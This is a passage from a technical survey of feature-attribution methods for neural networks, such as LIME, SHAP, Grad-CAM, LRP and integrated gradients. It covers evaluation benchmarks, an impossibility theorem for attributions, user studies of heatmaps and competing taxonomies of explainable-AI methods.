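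In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) added KernelSHAP to the test and included negative scores. One measure, specificity, is the share of relevance on the wrong pictures that is correctly negative. They recommend LRP and SHAP on ImageNet, but no method did well on every measure, and the best average specificity for ResNet-50 was below 0.6. They also note that a method could get a perfect Focus score by putting all its relevance on one pixel of the right picture.

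Fresz and colleagues checked whether the methods ranked in the same order on different mosaics, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the Focus score with ResNet-50, agreement was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet. It stayed below 0.6 with VGG-11, a smaller network. The best method for one network or picture may therefore not be the best for another.

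### Agreement between measures

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It evaluates 17 methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, Grad-CAM and LRP, with 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness (stability under small changes) and complexity (how concise the map is). It uses three types of data: photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds. For each type, there are three datasets and three network designs. In total, the benchmark has 7,560 combinations.

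For each combination, Klein and colleagues ranked the methods with every measure, then tested whether each method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. For KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (another name for GradientSHAP), the measures agreed in a large majority of cases on images. For Score-CAM, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and a method that covers one patch at a time, the measures agreed in only about 27% of cases. How much the measures disagreed depended little on the dataset or the network.

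A study that uses one or two measures can reach almost any verdict on some methods. Klein and colleagues found that earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about Grad-CAM. They also found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness, which conflicts with the results of Hooker and colleagues.

Expected Gradients ranked first overall in LATEC, which combines each measure's results over the datasets and networks, ranks the methods, and then averages the ranks over the measures. This reduces the influence of any single odd measure, but it can't remove a bias that many measures share, such as a reliance on unnatural masked images. For example, the three complexity measures agreed almost perfectly, but they rated Grad-CAM and related methods as more complex than methods whose maps look far noisier. All three treat each pixel separately, so they penalise a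 compact region for containing many pixels.

Newer tests have not ranked the methods consistently. Integrated gradients made far fewer errors than Grad-CAM in Schwenke and Atzmueller's (2025) tests on logical rules, but Grad-CAM tied for first in Poolpol and colleagues' (2026) tests on breast scans.

### The impossibility theorem

Many users want to know not only which inputs mattered but also what would happen if an input changed. They may ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of a loan, or whether a diagnosis would change without the watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for such questions.

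The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Two assumptions are needed:

- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image or the training data will usually do.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

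Suppose a user wants to tell whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near its current value, and sees only the scores. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of answering "rises" for any model that rises, and the sensitivity the lowest probability of answering "falls" for any model that falls. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee.

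Three functions of one input show why. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Function | Complete score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | −2 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |

All three models equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives each the same score. But near the input, the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat. The proof constructs such pairs of models for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart.

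The scores in the table still correctly divide the change from the baseline, but the theorem rules out an inference that people often draw from them. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the overall result.

The study also looked at averages, because a worst-case result might matter little if bad cases were rare. For a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the score disagreed with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases, provided the baseline met a certain condition. On networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The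 image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they don't show how well the methods work for regions.

The theorem doesn't rule out every way of predicting how a model's output responds to a change in its input. The gradient is exact for a small enough change, and almost any method works if the model is linear. A user can also test the change directly by running the model on many altered inputs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models whose output changes by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The theorem doesn't cover LIME and Grad-CAM because they lack completeness, but their answers may still be unreliable.

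SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both requirements in the theorem, but it limits what a user can conclude from their scores about nearby changes to the input. Some later summaries state this result too broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

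### Evidence from people

Doctors may use a heatmap to locate disease rather than to check the model. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with a benchmark set by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on small findings and those with complex shapes. A poor match could come from the explanation or from a network that used the wrong part of the scan, so the study measures how safely doctors can rely on a map to locate disease, not how faithfully the map reflects the model.

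In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues also studied whether heatmaps help people reject a faulty model. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
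|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. Most said that the background model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the normal model's. A heatmap can thus reveal a planted fault to a researcher looking for it without leading an ordinary user to reject the model. The wolf-and-husky study of LIME had a more encouraging result, but its participants had machine learning training.

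The 2020 paper also cites a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new pictures. Fresz and colleagues warn that users tend to overestimate their understanding, so such a prediction task is more informative than asking people whether they understand a model. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations, so users cannot assume that every heatmap accurately reflects the model.

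## How surveys classify the methods

Surveys of explainable AI classify the same methods by different criteria. Some group them by how they compute their scores, others by what the user sees or by the underlying formula. Two methods grouped together in one survey may therefore be separated in another.

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found three distinctions in common: whether people can understand the model directly or need a post-hoc explanation, whether a method is model-agnostic or model-specific, and whether it is local or global. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses all three and adds the type of explanation, such as feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. Under the three shared distinctions, LIME is model-agnostic, while Grad-CAM is model-specific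 because it needs access to the network's internals. Grad-CAM and LRP fall into the same category, since both are post hoc, model-specific and local.

### Algorithm and output format

*Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Das and Rad, 2020) covers work from 2007 to 2020 and classifies it by scope, methodology and usage. Earlier general surveys had used scope and usage, so methodology is its main addition. This category separates backpropagation methods, which compute scores in a backward pass from the output, from perturbation methods, which alter the input and usually need only forward passes. The distinction is a good guide to a method's speed and the model access it requires, but it groups LIME, which fits a regression, with methods that simply cover a patch of the input and observe the output.

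Das and Rad's third dimension, usage, separates "model-intrinsic" methods from post-hoc ones. They call any method that depends on the model's architecture intrinsic. Taken literally, that would include Grad-CAM and LRP, although both explain an already trained network. The definition merges whether the explanation is built into the model with whether computing it requires the model's internals.

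Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, sort methods by whether the user receives numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. They began with about 170 peer-reviewed publications from Google Scholar and followed the reference lists until they found nothing new. The format affects who can use an explanation. According to Speith, Vilone and Longo think numbers suit experts better than laypeople.

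This scheme classifies methods by output format. SHAP is numerical, LRP is visual and LIME is mixed, although all three produce signed scores. The format depends on how the scores are displayed. SHAP scores for a loan application are usually listed as numbers, while the same calculation on a photograph gives a heatmap.

### Two sets of seven families

The most mathematical scheme comes from Deng and colleagues, who sort the methods twice. Their first set of families follows the formulas that the methods' designers wrote down:

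- modified gradients, such as guided backpropagation
- gradient times input
- layer-by-layer backpropagation
- perturbation
- a search for the smallest set of inputs whose removal hurts the output most
- local surrogates, which are simple models fitted around one input
- attention weights

The second set regroups the methods by formulas that researchers later proved they share. It includes the feature-additive family, which is Lundberg and Lee's class of methods that give a constant plus one weight per unit, and the Taylor-interaction family, which contains the fourteen methods that differ in how they divide individual and joint effects.

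Methods in the "modified gradient times input" family replace the derivative of each neuron's activation function with another quantity. LRP's basic rule uses the neuron's output divided by its input. With a ReLU, this ratio is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the same as the derivative, so the scores equal gradient times input. With tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, the ratio and the derivative differ. At an input of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07, so LRP passes much more relevance through the neuron than gradient times input would.

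The path-integral family contains integrated gradients and, less obviously, the Shapley value. With three features, the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1) are opposite corners of a cube. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them, while the Shapley value averages over routes along the edges, one for each order in which the features can be added. For example, one route passes through (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

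The feature-removal family covers 26 methods, which differ in what replaces a missing feature, which quantity they observe, and how they summarise the results. SAGE differs from ordinary Shapley values in the quantity it observes, which is the model's loss. Removing one input at a time and computing Shapley values can use the same masked outputs and differ only in how they summarise them.

Of the two remaining families, the game-theoretic one contains methods that take a weighted average of an input's marginal contributions, with weights that follow from a chosen set of axioms. The other, nonnegative backpropagation, contains methods such as LRP's positive-only rule, which never reverse a score's sign as they pass it back through the network.

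| Method | Family by original formula | Families by shared mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Local surrogate | Feature-additive, feature-removal |
| Shapley value | Perturbation | Feature-additive, game-theoretic, path-integral, feature-removal, Taylor-interaction |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient times input | Taylor-interaction |
| LRP, epsilon rule | Layer-by-layer backpropagation | Feature-additive, modified gradient times input, Taylor-interaction |
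| LRP, positive-only rule | Layer-by-layer backpropagation | Nonnegative-backpropagation, Taylor-interaction |

Deng and colleagues suggest that a method is more likely to be theoretically sound if it belongs to many of the families in the second set, though this doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. The Shapley value belongs to five and integrated gradients to four. These counts are weak evidence because they depend on which connections researchers have tried to prove, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their map may miss some. The families also overlap. For example, a method that averages marginal contributions over the orders in which features are added counts as game-theoretic and as a path integral for much the same reason.

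### Hidden choices and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey, whose survey appeared in July 2026, start from the decisions that a user makes, often without noticing. They name five:

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated gradients |
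| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local | LIME, covering patches |
| Conservation rule | What quantity the network passes back | LRP |

This scheme shows differences between versions of a method that share a name. For example, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives only one formula for SHAP, which uses conditional averages, while KernelSHAP uses marginal averages by default. This choice of average reversed the explanation for the mortgage customer described in the section on SHAP.

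Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then comparing value functions and baselines, then estimating each method's approximation error. A researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. Krishna and colleagues' comparison of region scores with pixel scores would fail the first check. Applied strictly, though, the principle allows few comparisons, because the methods differ mainly in the choices it requires them to share.

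The survey also tabulates nine mathematical properties, with a tick where a method always has the property under its original assumptions and a circle where this depends on the circumstances. KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and LRP get ticks for completeness, LIME gets a circle and Grad-CAM gets neither. The tick overstates LRP's completeness, because the epsilon rule and the network's biases both absorb relevance.

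A companion table of test results lists LRP's epsilon rule as passing the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, but their 2018 study did not test LRP directly. The entry is presumably based on the rule's equivalence with gradient times input, which holds only in certain networks.

The most practical part of the survey is a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions:

- **The question:** the model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed for display; the baseline.
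- **The method:** the value function or perturbation distribution; the path or sampling strategy; the mathematical properties that hold; the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty.
- **The evidence:** the result of a randomisation test; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that could apply.

The second item covers granularity. Sarpong and Commey state that scores for pixels, superpixels, tokens and words are not directly comparable unless the author explains how the smaller units map onto the larger ones.

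The survey is less current than its date suggests because its literature search ended in April 2025 and, with one exception, targeted work published by the end of 2024. SPEX, H-Sets and the normalized relevance measure came later. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models "largely an open problem" and recommend no method for them.

### The placement of Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a good test of these schemes because it combines gradients with the activations of a hidden layer. Das and Rad list class activation maps among the backpropagation methods, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* groups Grad-CAM with saliency maps as a gradient-based method. Both labels correctly suggest that Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals and runs quickly. But Grad-CAM differs from a saliency map in scoring activations on a coarse grid instead of pixels. The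 backpropagation label also fits the related methods CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM badly, because they need no backward pass.

In the first scheme of Deng and colleagues, Grad-CAM is a gradient-times-input method. The general formula for that family is

ai = (average gradient for xi) · (xi − bi)

where bi is the baseline value. This placement reveals a real resemblance to integrated gradients, which also multiplies an average gradient by a change from a baseline. For Grad-CAM, xi is a value in a feature map and the baseline is zero. What the formula leaves open is the kind of average. Integrated gradients averages over points on a path and keeps a separate average for each input, while Grad-CAM averages over positions and gives the whole map one weight. HiResCAM skips this averaging, so it is closer to plain gradient times input.

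Sarpong and Commey give the CAM family its own row in their summary table and describe it as a "spatial gradient projection" for CNNs that produces a two-dimensional heatmap. Elsewhere in the survey, they include it in the gradient and backpropagation family. The separate row is more useful for someone comparing heatmaps because it indicates that the scores belong to a hidden layer and that the software then enlarges them. But the row's description is too narrow, since Score-CAM uses no gradients and researchers now often apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers.

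The five hidden choices don't include the layer that Grad-CAM explains, and the checklist doesn't name it. A paper could therefore address every item without reporting this layer, the setting that most affects its heatmaps. The audit by Wall and colleagues suggests that such omissions are common.

### Conflicts between taxonomies

Speith compared how several taxonomies classify the same popular methods. They include those by Vilone and Longo, Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, and Samek and Müller. Samek and Müller also co-wrote *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, the review that the section on LRP drew on.

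| Taxonomy | LIME | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelov and colleagues | Surrogate model | Feature-oriented | Pixel-based |
| Belle and Papantonis | Explanation by simplification | Feature relevance | – |
| McDermid and colleagues | Feature importance, by perturbation | Feature importance, by perturbation | – |
| Samek and Müller | Explaining with surrogates | – | Leveraging structure |
| Vilone and Longo | Mixed | Numerical | Visual |

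Some of the differences are only in wording. "Explanation by simplification" means fitting a surrogate model, although a newcomer might take it to mean simplifying the network itself. Other entries differ because the authors sorted by different criteria. LIME perturbs the input, fits a surrogate model and produces feature scores, so three of its labels are compatible.

Surveys conflict more sharply over integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based, whereas Samek and Müller put integrated gradients with the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with those that use the network's structure. Both classifications are defensible, but treating the categories as exclusive is a mistake, because each method compares the input with a reference, which resembles perturbation, and also passes information back through the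 network.

Speith finds the same mistake in taxonomies that put simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation on one level. LIME could belong to all four. Some of these taxonomies also leave no room for model-specific methods that give local or visual explanations, which would exclude Grad-CAM and LRP. Speith calls this layout highly misleading but still considers the mixed type best suited to newcomers, because it combines the most important distinctions and comes with many examples.

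Søgaard (2022), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and judged each to be redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of them were classified inconsistently. One of the four was LIME, which most authors call local but Das and Rad call both local and global, probably because it has a global extension, SP-LIME.

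Søgaard also finds redundancy in Das and Rad's scheme, where every gradient-based method is post hoc and every intrinsic method is global. If one label always implies another, the second adds no information. But a combination of labels that fits no existing method might describe one that nobody has invented yet, and Søgaard says that finding such gaps is one purpose of a taxonomy. The criticism that Das and Rad's two kinds of algorithm omit some methods is fair, though their timeline labels these "other".

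Søgaard raises more serious objections to the common distinctions. "Post hoc" means after a prediction for a local method but after training for a global one. The boundary between model-agnostic and model-specific methods also shifts as architectures change. The "model-agnostic" label for DynamicLRP, discussed in the section on LRP, is an example.

### Proposed remedies

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that records several properties of each method separately: when the explanation arises, its scope, the access it needs, how it works, what it produces and in what format. A method can have more than one value for a property. For example, LIME can produce both a surrogate model and feature scores. Speith also suggests a searchable database of methods and a decision tree whose questions lead users to a suitable one.

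Keeping the properties separate removes many of the conflicts, but surveys can still disagree about a method's value for each property. Earlier taxonomies classed counterfactual explanations as local or as example-based, while Speith classes them as feature relevance and proposes subcategories to distinguish them from ordinary relevance scores. Speith also considers adding fidelity as a property, arguing that model-specific methods represent the model better because they use its internals. Guided backpropagation is a counterexample, because it uses the model's internals but did badly in the randomisation tests.

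Søgaard prefers a scheme with only two distinctions. A method is backward if it passes gradients or relevance back through the network, and forward otherwise. It is global if it fits new parameters to the model's behaviour on a sample of data, and local otherwise. LRP and integrated gradients are local and backward, while LIME is local and forward.

Under a literal reading of this definition, LIME should be global because it fits the weights of a linear model. Søgaard still classifies it as local, apparently because global methods typically need a representative sample of data, whereas LIME needs only one input and its masked copies.

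Whether LIME counts as local or global matters because Søgaard infers from the definitions that local methods cannot be unfaithful. On this view, they only read quantities off the model, which people may then misinterpret. But LIME's linear model can misrepresent the network, as the dog picture in the section on LIME showed, so the inference fails if LIME is local. If LIME is global, the inference can still hold, but the scheme contradicts the usual view that LIME explains single predictions.

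Grad-CAM scores a hidden layer and concept relevance propagation can score hidden neurons, so there are exceptions to Søgaard's view that local backward methods give scores only at the input. Søgaard also argues that methods in different categories can never be equivalent. The forward Shapley calculation and the backward integrated gradients method give identical scores on 2·x1 + x2·x3 with a baseline of zeros, but they differ on other functions, so they are not equivalent in general. Still, a strict division between forward and backward methods hides how closely these two are related.

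### The methods side by side

The main dimensions in these surveys mostly leave out the size of the unit being scored and whether a score belongs to one feature or to several jointly, though both matter when comparing heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey come closest to covering them. Their checklist includes an item on granularity, and their table of path methods distinguishes scores for single features from scores for pairs.

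The table below includes both properties. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on the method's settings or version. For example, Das and Rad describe SHAP's unit on images as a group of superpixels, but it can be as small as one colour channel of a single pixel. Grad-CAM's unit depends on the chosen layer, and LRP can stop at a hidden layer instead of continuing to the input.

The access entries refer to what the calculation needs. KernelSHAP needs only inputs and outputs, while TreeSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need the model's internals. All the methods explain one prediction at a time, or one similarity score for BiLRP. SP-LIME, SAGE and SpRAy extend the same ideas to a whole model.

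Completeness also varies within some rows. GradientSHAP's scores only approximate the right total because the method uses sampling. The Shapley interaction index lacks completeness when it scores sets of features, but Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Integrated Hessians have it. The scores from the normalized relevance measure always add up to one, so they show how relevance is divided but not how large the output was.

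| Method | Unit scored | Single or joint | Scope | Access needed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Superpixel, word or table column* | Single | Local | Inputs and outputs | Not in general* |
| SHAP | Pixel, patch, superpixel, word or table column* | Single | Local | Inputs and outputs, or internals* | Yes* |
| Grad-CAM | Grid cell in a hidden layer* | Single | Local | Internals | No |
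| LRP | Pixel, token or hidden neuron* | Single | Local | Internals | Depends on the rule and the biases* |
| Interaction indices | Set of inputs, up to a chosen size* | Joint | Local | Inputs and outputs, or internals* | Depends on the index* |
| LRP-based joint relevance | Pair of features, walk or group of neurons* | Joint | Local | Internals | Depends on the method, rule and biases* |
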